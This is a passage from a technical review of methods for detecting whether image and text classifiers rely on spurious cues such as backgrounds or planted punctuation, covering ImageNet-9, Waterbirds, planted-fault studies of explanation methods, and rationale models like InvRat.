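The simplest correction is to sort the photographs into bins by object size and compare right and wrong predictions within each bin. If $\pi_b$ is the fraction of all photographs in bin $b$, the corrected gap is

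$$\Delta = \sum_b \pi_b \left(\bar{O}_{b,\,\text{correct}} - \bar{O}_{b,\,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

In the example, the difference is zero in both bins, so $\Delta = 0$. On real photographs, any remaining gap must have some other cause.

If there are too few photographs for bins, she can rescale each share instead. For an object that covers $s$ of the 196 patches, random groups have an average share of $s/196$, and the highest possible share is $s/39$ or 1, whichever is smaller. The rescaled share

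$$\frac{O - s/196}{\min(1,\ s/39) - s/196}$$

is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for one that puts as many patches on the object as it can. In the example it averages 0.72 for correct predictions and 0.73 for wrong ones, so the gap disappears. Bins are safer, because a rescaled share of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for a distant duck as for one that fills the frame.

She can also vary the size directly. Nauen and colleagues developed a tool that cuts out the object, fills the hole, and pastes the object onto a chosen background at a chosen size and position. They built it mainly to produce training images, but they also used it to test for size and background biases. By pasting the same duck onto the same lake at several sizes, the engineer can see how fast errors increase as the duck shrinks.

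The tool may bias tests of the background. It generates up to three cut-outs per image and uses six trained classifiers to choose among them, preferring a cut-out that leaves a background they no longer assign to the object's class. For a spider on its web, this may favour a cut-out that includes the web. The remaining background would then contain less evidence for "spider" than the real background, and a test with it would underestimate how much a classifier relies on backgrounds.

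### Accurate predictions from the background

An earlier version of the object-share measure gives reason to doubt that relying on the object always coincides with predicting correctly. Szandała and Maciejewski retrained a ResNet-50 on nine classes, made GradCAM heat maps, and computed the share of each map's total importance inside a box an object detector drew.

| Class | Importance inside the box | Accuracy |
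|---|---|---|
| dog | 85.3% | 96.2% |
| camel | 74.2% | 22.7% |
| musical instrument | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| snowboard | 28.0% | 82.3% |

The network recognised snowboards well although most of the importance lay outside the box, apparently in the sky. It usually failed on camels although most of the importance lay inside. Across all nine classes, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.04. Nine classes is a small sample, and GradCAM maps are not guaranteed to be faithful. But the snowboards show why comparing right and wrong predictions can miss a fault. If nearly every snowboard in the test set has sky behind it, a network that relies on the sky will be right, and predictions with a low object share will be among the correct ones.

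The engineer should therefore also list the classes with the lowest object share, whatever their accuracy. Szandała and Maciejewski did this with VGG-11, an older network, on all the ImageNet classes. Many low scores were false alarms, either because the detector couldn't recognize the object or because the class was a landscape. The low score for the black-and-gold garden spider was not a false alarm, as 11% of the importance fell inside the box and the maps highlighted the web. The researchers then pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web. The network had labelled the two pictures correctly when they were separate, but labelled the combination a black-and-gold garden spider.

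A single picture can't show how often this happens, but it is better evidence about the cause than the heat maps, because the researchers changed the picture and recorded the network's output.

### Replacing the background

When a group contains both the duck and the lake, object share can't show which of them determined the group's score. To find out, the engineer replaces the lake with a lawn, leaves the duck in place, and runs the converted model in stages.

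| Background, masks and weights | First group: weight, score | Second group: weight, score | Waterbird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake, original masks and weights | 0.7, 4.0 | 0.3, 2.0 | 3.4 |
| lawn, both frozen | 0.7, 3.5 | 0.3, −1.5 | 2.0 |
| lawn, masks frozen, weights recomputed | 1.0, 3.5 | 0, −1.5 | 3.5 |
| lawn, both recomputed | 0.8, 1.5 | 0.2, −1.5 | 0.9 |

With the masks and weights frozen, only the background inside the groups can affect the output. The score falls by 1.4. Of this, 0.35 comes from the water around the duck in the first group, and 1.05 from the second group, which now contains only lawn.

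When the group selector recomputes the weights, it drops the lawn, and the score rises to 3.5. When the mask generator runs again, its masks no longer cover the whole duck, and the score falls to 0.9. This drop of 2.6 is the background's influence through selection. If the engineer had stopped before rerunning the generator, she would have concluded that the background hardly matters. The model does worse on lawns whether the drop comes from selection leakage or from a generator that relied on the water to locate the duck.

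She has to run the same stages for the landbird score, since the higher of the two scores determines the label. She can then count how often the label changes at each stage over many photographs. The original model has no masks to freeze, so she can only compare its labels before and after the swap.

Rough edges or the wrong lighting can also change the prediction, so she puts a different lake behind the same duck as a control. The effect of the background is the difference between the results on the lawn and on the new lake.

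### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built this control into ImageNet-9, a test that works for any image classifier and doesn't require explanations of its predictions. They merged ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test photographs each. They used an algorithm to cut out the objects, then removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

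In the *Mixed-Same* version, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same class. In *Mixed-Rand*, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it contains no information about the label. The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad classes.

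ResNet-50 was right on 96.2% of the unaltered photographs, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. The control matters because 13.9 of the 19.9 points lost between the unaltered photographs and Mixed-Rand were lost even when the background came from the right class. Part of the 13.9 may still reflect reliance on the background, since a seabird pasted into a forest counts as Mixed-Same if the forest came from a photograph of a woodpecker. The 6.0-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is therefore a cautious estimate of how much the model relies on the background.

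Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts, and most backgrounds do much less harm. The most misleading insect background made a network classify 52% of the other objects placed on it as insects.

Their claim that a network needs the background to classify 35% of the photographs correctly is weaker. These are the photographs that the network got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. Some of these mistakes may come from rough edges or from a new background that suggests another class, so the network might have recognised the same object on a plain wall.

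A model can use the background when it is the only evidence without depending on it when the object is also visible. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also tended to have smaller gaps. MobileNet-v3, a small network, guessed right on 15.7% of backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points, while ResNet-50 guessed right on 17.8% and had a gap of 6.0. Likewise, a high score for a group that shows only the lake doesn't establish that the model depends on the lake when the object is visible.

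The background pictures still contained some information about the object, because covering its bounding box left the size of the box visible. A network trained only on objects against a black background classified about 23% of the background pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Newer networks

Aniraj and colleagues ran ImageNet-9 on several newer vision transformers in their 2025 paper. The table compares two models from DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained on unlabeled images, with the researchers' own two-stage model and the 2020 results.

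| Network | Unaltered | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 (2020 test) | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 (2020 test) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| Two-stage model | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

DINOv2 ViT-B is far more accurate than the 2020 ResNet-50 on altered photographs, but the two models have the same gap. The two-stage model's gap is less than half as large, though its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 0.6 points lower. This is good evidence that restricting the predictor to selected regions reduces reliance on the background, but the improvement may be smaller on ordinary photographs because the edges of a pasted object could make the object easier for the first stage to find.

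Accuracy on standard tests is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when the background changes. The methods compared in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training networks from images and captions, had nearly the same accuracy on standard tests but lost different amounts. Moayeri (2022) found in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* that adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately misleading changes to its input, made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object.

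Some papers summarise background reliance in ways that are easy to misread. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines *object focus* as 1 minus the background gap, so a gap of 6.0 points gives an object focus of 0.94. That doesn't mean that 94% of the evidence comes from the object. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture has the same accuracy on both versions, so its object focus is a perfect 1. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) introduces Attention-on-Objects, a measure of where a vision transformer's attention falls. It resembles object share, but attention to a patch doesn't show that the patch affected the prediction.

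*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studies a different kind of classifier, built from an image generator. It tries each class name as a prompt and picks the one that lets the generator reconstruct the photograph with the least error. The paper reports that more of this error falls on the background than on the object throughout the process, and concludes that large backgrounds dominate the classification. The location of the error alone doesn't establish this, because the label depends on differences in error between prompts. If a lake in the background adds 50 units of error under both "waterbird" and "landbird", it doesn't affect the choice. A map of the difference in error between the two prompts would be more informative, and swapping the background would test the claim directly.

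### When the background is a legitimate clue

A large background gap can be legitimate, because some classes name a scene rather than an object. VGG-11's heat maps for "valley" had only 8% of their importance inside the detected boxes, and in one photograph the detector had picked out a person while the network correctly used the landscape. The engineer should leave scene classes out of her average or report them separately. ImageNet-S has outlines for only 919 of the 1,000 classes, but one example in the Sum-of-Parts paper is a grocery store, where it is hard to say what counts as background.

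Water in the background is useful evidence for a duck when the bird is blurred or far away. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use backgrounds this way. A network they trained on Mixed-Rand scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than one trained on ordinary photographs, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will work. Suppose one classifier uses the water and is right on 96% of birds in their usual surroundings and 76% of birds elsewhere, while another ignores it and is right on 90% of both. If $q$ is the fraction of birds in unusual surroundings, the first is more accurate overall when

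$$96 - 20q > 90,$$

that is, when fewer than 30% of the birds are out of place. If the application is to count ducks on a reservoir, she might keep the first classifier. If it is to find waterbirds that have strayed onto farmland, she shouldn't, because those are the cases on which it fails.

Overall accuracy can also hide which patients a model gets wrong. Aniraj and colleagues tested their model on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where chest tubes can bias the result. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube is strong evidence of the condition. But a network that relies on the tube will tend to miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, and those patients need the network most.

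If reliance on the background turns out to be a fault, the user can correct it in the two-stage model without retraining. The model divides the object into parts that keep roughly the same meaning from one photograph to the next, so if one part consistently covers something irrelevant, the user can exclude it from every prediction. Sum-of-Parts has no direct equivalent, because the same numbered group may cover the duck in one photograph and the lake in another.

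Aniraj and colleagues also automate the choice by leaving out each part in turn on a validation set and dropping those whose removal consistently improves accuracy. This requires validation photographs in which birds and backgrounds often don't match. If nearly all the waterbirds in those photographs are on water too, removing a part that covers the water will lower accuracy, and the procedure will keep that part.

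## Tests with faults planted on purpose

When the engineer swaps backgrounds, she learns about one classifier, but not how often its explanations would have led her to a fault, because she has no list of its real faults. Researchers plant a fault to get around this. They add a false cue to the training data, train a model that relies on it, and look for the cue in the model's explanations. If a built-in guarantee makes debugging more reliable, built-in explanations should reveal planted cues more often than post-hoc ones, or raise fewer false alarms.

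The researchers first have to confirm that the model relies on the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this with a *spurious score*. If the cue goes with class $j$ in the training data, the score is

$$P\big(\text{label is } j \text{ with the cue added} \mid \text{label was not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

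If the engineer pastes a lake behind 100 birds that her classifier had labelled "landbird", and 90 of the labels change to "waterbird", the score for water is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model faulty if it scores above 0.85 for one of their cues, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all of them. They leave out models in between, though many real faults probably fall in that range. The ordinary Waterbirds network correctly labelled 60% of images with the combination of bird and background it handled worst, so it would probably score well under 0.85.

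### Randomised weights

The earliest of these tests damages the network instead of the data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and regenerated the heat maps. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network had learned.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on VGG-16, randomizing its layers from the last to the first. Several methods that change how gradients pass back through the network, including Guided Backprop, gave nearly the same maps after the higher layers were randomized. Their maps would therefore look normal even if a programming error had wiped out the layers that determine the label.

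Weiqiu You and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as evidence that post-hoc attributions fail sanity checks for faithfulness. That claim is too broad, since the 2020 results single out one family of methods.

Built-in explanations don't pass this test automatically either. Randomising only the last layer of the predictor in Sum-of-Parts changes the groups' logits but not the masks or group weights, because neither the mask generator nor the group selector uses that layer. An engineer who looked only at the groups and weights would miss the fault. The contributions would still add up to the output, so the explanation would faithfully describe the broken model. In FRESH, the first network produces the extract, so a fault in the second network wouldn't change it.

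### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study also planted a false cue in the data by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. Given pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

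They then compared the maps of 15 post-hoc methods with two reference maps, using *structural similarity*, which is 1 for identical pictures. One reference gave all the importance to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored below 0.08. The other reference was weighted by each method's own map for the empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it.

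Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a planted background. For the two variants, that conclusion rests on the second reference, where they scored highest. But a method used to make its own reference can score well just by being consistent, wherever its maps point. The evidence for the other thirteen is better, but it doesn't include a comparison with a normal model, so a method that marks the sky in any photograph would also have passed.

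Other faults were harder to find. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model trained with the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This isn't surprising, because a wrong label has no location that a map could mark. The researchers also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked fairly similar to those of a network trained on clothing (similarity 0.70), so someone comparing them by eye could easily have missed that they ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders (correlation about 0.001).

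In one study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, along with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
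| trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the model with planted backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mostly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. This is a problem for the engineer, because her classifier labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and she would have to judge it by the maps alone. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the labels when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

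### Cues the tester doesn't know about

In the 2020 test, the researchers knew where the false cue was when they judged the maps. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can help someone without that knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, then compared maps from faulty and normal models, again by structural similarity. The results for gradient maps and the hospital tag are below.

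| Gradient map | Compared with | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty model, tag in the picture | a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| normal model, tag in the picture | a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| faulty model, no tag | normal model, no tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The faulty models' maps marked the tag, but so did the maps of the normal models, even though those models ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal model's map came closer than the faulty model's to marking only the tag. Across all four gradient-based methods and all three datasets, the faulty model's lead on this measure ranged from −0.05 to 0.21. An engineer who sees the tag marked therefore can't conclude much about whether the model uses it.

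Structural similarity may exaggerate the problem. It counts shared blank areas as similarity, so two maps that are black nearly everywhere score high even if their few bright pixels differ. The researchers' baseline, the near-zero similarity of two pictures of random noise, doesn't correct for this.

They take the last row of the table as a sign that the maps give no warning when the cue is unknown. But by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so most of these maps did differ between the two models. Interpreting this difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ when only the random starting point changes. In practice, the engineer has no second model for comparison.

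A heat map can mark only what is in the image, and a self-attributing network can group only features that are there. With either method, the engineer therefore needs test images that contain the cue. Water is easy to test for because it appears in nearly every picture of a waterbird. But both methods would miss a hospital's tag if her test set had no X-rays from that hospital.

The gradient-based methods had trouble detecting the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought to test. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV found both without false alarms, but it also had trouble detecting the blur.

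Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told only some of the participants about possible false cues. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
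| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

They conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants who didn't know about the cues, because none led them to reject the faulty model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, which might be enough to make an engineer run another test. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, who also had no warning, were much better at spotting the snow behind the wolves, perhaps because snow is easy to see and name.

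*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes one score for all types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used a different measure for each type, which makes it hard to compare heat maps with concepts.

### Punctuation in film reviews

Researchers have also planted cues in the training data of models that select words before they predict. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a comma or a full stop to film reviews. In one half of the training data, 90% of positive reviews got a comma and 90% of negative ones got a full stop, while the rest got the opposite mark. In the other half, the figure was 70%. They reversed the cue in the test reviews, where the marks matched the labels 10% or 30% of the time. A model that used only the marks would be right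 on 80% of the training reviews and 20% of the test reviews.

RNP, an older design that trains its generator and predictor together, was right on 72.25% of the test reviews, and its extracts included the planted mark in 78.24% of them. Chang and colleagues count this as a failure because commas don't explain a film's rating. For debugging, it is closer to a success, because the model had learned a false cue and its extracts usually showed it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such extracts may be faithful to the model.

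The 78% detection rate is uncertain for two reasons. Someone reading the extracts might dismiss a comma as harmless without counting how often commas occur with positive labels. The experiment also doesn't show how often RNP would select the same marks if they carried no information. Generators trained this way can pick meaningless punctuation from clean data too, as in the earlier example of a review reduced to a full stop.

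Their own model, InvRat, adds a second predictor that also receives the number of the half each review comes from. If the extract contains only the planted mark, this number helps, because a comma means "positive" with probability 0.9 in one half and 0.7 in the other. If the extract contains the words that really determine the rating, the number shouldn't help. In the simplest version, the generator therefore minimises

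$$L + \lambda\,(L - L')$$

where $L$ is the prediction error without the number, $L'$ is the error with it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. For extracts with only the mark, $L$ is 0.500 and $L'$ is 0.468, so the generator pays a penalty. InvRat never selected the planted marks, and its accuracy on the test reviews was 87.05%.

Chang and colleagues say that InvRat can rule out unwanted features without anyone knowing the pattern beforehand, but in their test they knew the pattern and gave the cue a different strength in each half of the data. If they had added the comma to 80% of positive reviews in both halves, $L$ and $L'$ would have been equal, and InvRat would not have penalized the generator for selecting it. An engineer could use InvRat only if she could divide her photographs, for example by lake and by season, into groups where the link between waterbirds and water differed.

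They also used beer reviews, in which drinkers rate appearance, aroma and palate separately. A beer rated highly for one is usually rated highly for the others, so a model meant to predict the appearance rating can use sentences about taste. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers usually work with a version of these reviews from which others have removed the correlations by hand. Chang and colleagues instead trained on the reviews with the strongest correlations. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect, for 20-word extracts. The 3PLAYER model is trained to leave nothing useful in the words it doesn't select.

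| Aspect | RNP | 3PLAYER | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| appearance | 13.5 | 15.6 | 58.0 |
| aroma | 34.3 | 35.7 | 42.7 |
| palate | 19.8 | 20.7 | 44.0 |

On appearance, 3PLAYER was slightly more accurate than InvRat (82.6% against 81.3%), although most of the words it selected came from the wrong sentences. Accuracy alone could not have revealed this fault. The result is also odd, because these figures come from reviews in which the other ratings are least informative about appearance, so relying on the wrong sentences should have lowered accuracy. Selection leakage is one possible explanation.

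People can spot this kind of fault from the extracts alone. Chang and colleagues hid the other words and asked online workers which aspect each extract was about. Workers guessed the intended aspect most often from InvRat's extracts, whatever the extract length.

Later work found that it is difficult to remove a cue. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) planted punctuation in beer reviews and reports that RNP always selected it. The paper's own method, which looks for words with a causal effect on the label, still selected 37.9% of the planted marks for aroma and 3.0% for palate. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021), which compares a newer model with InvRat and others, reports that the best earlier methods still picked up false correlations. In one beer review from the related thesis *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), InvRat chose the wrong passages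 for palate and taste.

### Masked vision models on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset has a planted fault, since its makers chose which background went behind each bird. Aniraj and colleagues used it to test their two-stage model, iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps"). The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, where the background points to the wrong label.

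| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary training, no mask | 63.7% |
| Group DRO, no mask | 90.6% |
| fine-tuned DINOv2, no mask | 95.8% |
| input mask from a separate object finder | 95.2% |
| iFAM | 97.0% |
| input mask from the birds' true outlines | 97.2% |

Group DRO, the training method from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, needs a background label for every training photograph. iFAM does better without such labels and comes within 0.2 points of a model that receives the true outlines. But the improvement over ordinary training comes mostly from DINOv2's pretraining, which lets it reach 95.8% with the whole photograph as input. iFAM's mask adds 1.2 points to that, and the mask from the separate object finder adds nothing.

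Pretraining also helps on MetaShift, where the training photographs mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, and all test photographs are indoors. Worst-group accuracy was 62.1% with ordinary training and 76.8% with fine-tuned DINOv2.

These results show whether a model avoids the cue, but not whether its mask would have revealed the cue to someone who didn't know about it. iFAM's training rewards both accuracy and masks that divide the object into coherent parts, which steers the masks away from the water. A user who inspects the masks of a well-trained iFAM sees birds, because the model relies little on the water. If the model uses too many parts, some can cover an object that merely co-occurs with the label, and the mask then shows the cue.

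Aniraj and colleagues' model can also remove an unfamiliar object while it is in use. Each part has a prototype, a typical list of numbers for patches of that part. If a patch is further from its part's prototype than nearly all the training patches were, the model treats it as background. This may fix the prediction without anyone finding out what was wrong.

A mask can also come from outside the classifier. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses a general segmentation model to cut out objects before classifying them. On ImageNet-D pictures with misleading backgrounds, this reached 78.5%, compared with 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5, a model that processes both images and text. The outlines don't depend on what the classifier uses, so they can remove a cue but cannot show that the classifier would have used it.

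A plain selector is therefore better for finding false cues, while a well-trained iFAM is the better model to deploy. RNP is trained only to predict accurately from few words, so it tends to select whatever predicts the label, including a false cue. When a cue is missing from the selection, that is stronger evidence that the model didn't use it than a cue's absence from a heat map, though the cue can still have influenced the selection.

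### The right place but the wrong property

Even a mask that contains the cue can mislead the engineer, because it shows where the predictor's input came from but not which property of that input affected the prediction. Suppose most of her waterbird photographs come from a photographer whose lens blurs the background, and the classifier has learned that blur means "waterbird". Sum-of-Parts gives a high waterbird score to a group that covers the blurred lake, and she wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on water.

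To check, she replaces the lake with a lawn, and the label changes to "landbird". This doesn't confirm her conclusion, because her picture of the lawn was sharp and the swap removed the blur along with the water. If she now collects photographs of ducks on lawns, she may fix the fault by accident if they are sharp, but not if they are blurred. To separate the effect of the blur from that of the water, she has to change one property at a time, with a sharp lake and a blurred lawn.

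| Background | Classifier that uses water | Classifier that uses blur |
|---|---|---|
| blurred lake | waterbird | waterbird |
| sharp lawn | landbird | landbird |
| sharp lake | waterbird | landbird |
| blurred lawn | landbird | waterbird |

Both classifiers can have the same groups, weights and scores on the original photograph. Other cues are not confined to one part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A scanner can affect the whole image, so every group would carry the cue and none would stand out.

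Text has a similar problem. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) shows an extract for a beer's palate that consists of a planted marker for positive reviews and the words "very dark beer", which describe the beer's appearance. Both parts of the extract are wrong, and a reader can't tell which one the predictor used.

### Comparisons still missing

The test described earlier, in which You and colleagues asked online workers to guess the model's prediction, doesn't show whether the groups in Sum-of-Parts are easier to debug with. No method was clearly better, but the test was small. If each method got 300 answers and workers were right about half the time, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of at least 4 percentage points, or about 7 if the three workers always agreed. So only a difference of roughly 8 to 14 points would have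 been clear. The workers also weren't asked to find faults, and nobody had planted any.

The main experiments each leave out a different part of the comparison that the engineer needs.

| Study | Planted or known false cue | Built-in explanations | Post-hoc explanations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 and 2022 | yes | no | yes | whether maps and people find the fault |
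| Chang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | whether extracts contain the cue |
| Aniraj and colleagues | yes | yes | no | accuracy when the cue misleads |
| You and colleagues | no | yes | yes, converted | error, overlap with objects, people's guesses |

None of these tests compares how often people find the same planted fault using built-in and post-hoc explanations. Groups in Sum-of-Parts cover more of the object when the model is right, but this finding can't replace such a comparison because nobody knows which of those photographs had a misleading background.

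To run such an experiment, researchers could train one classifier with a planted cue and one without, then convert both to Sum-of-Parts. Because conversion changes the predictions, they would have to measure the spurious score again and compare only models with similar scores. One set of participants would see the groups and another would see heat maps, and neither would know about the cue. The researchers would count how many people named the cue in the faulty model and in the normal one. If half the participants found the fault with heat maps and 65% found it with groups, they would need about 170 people in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
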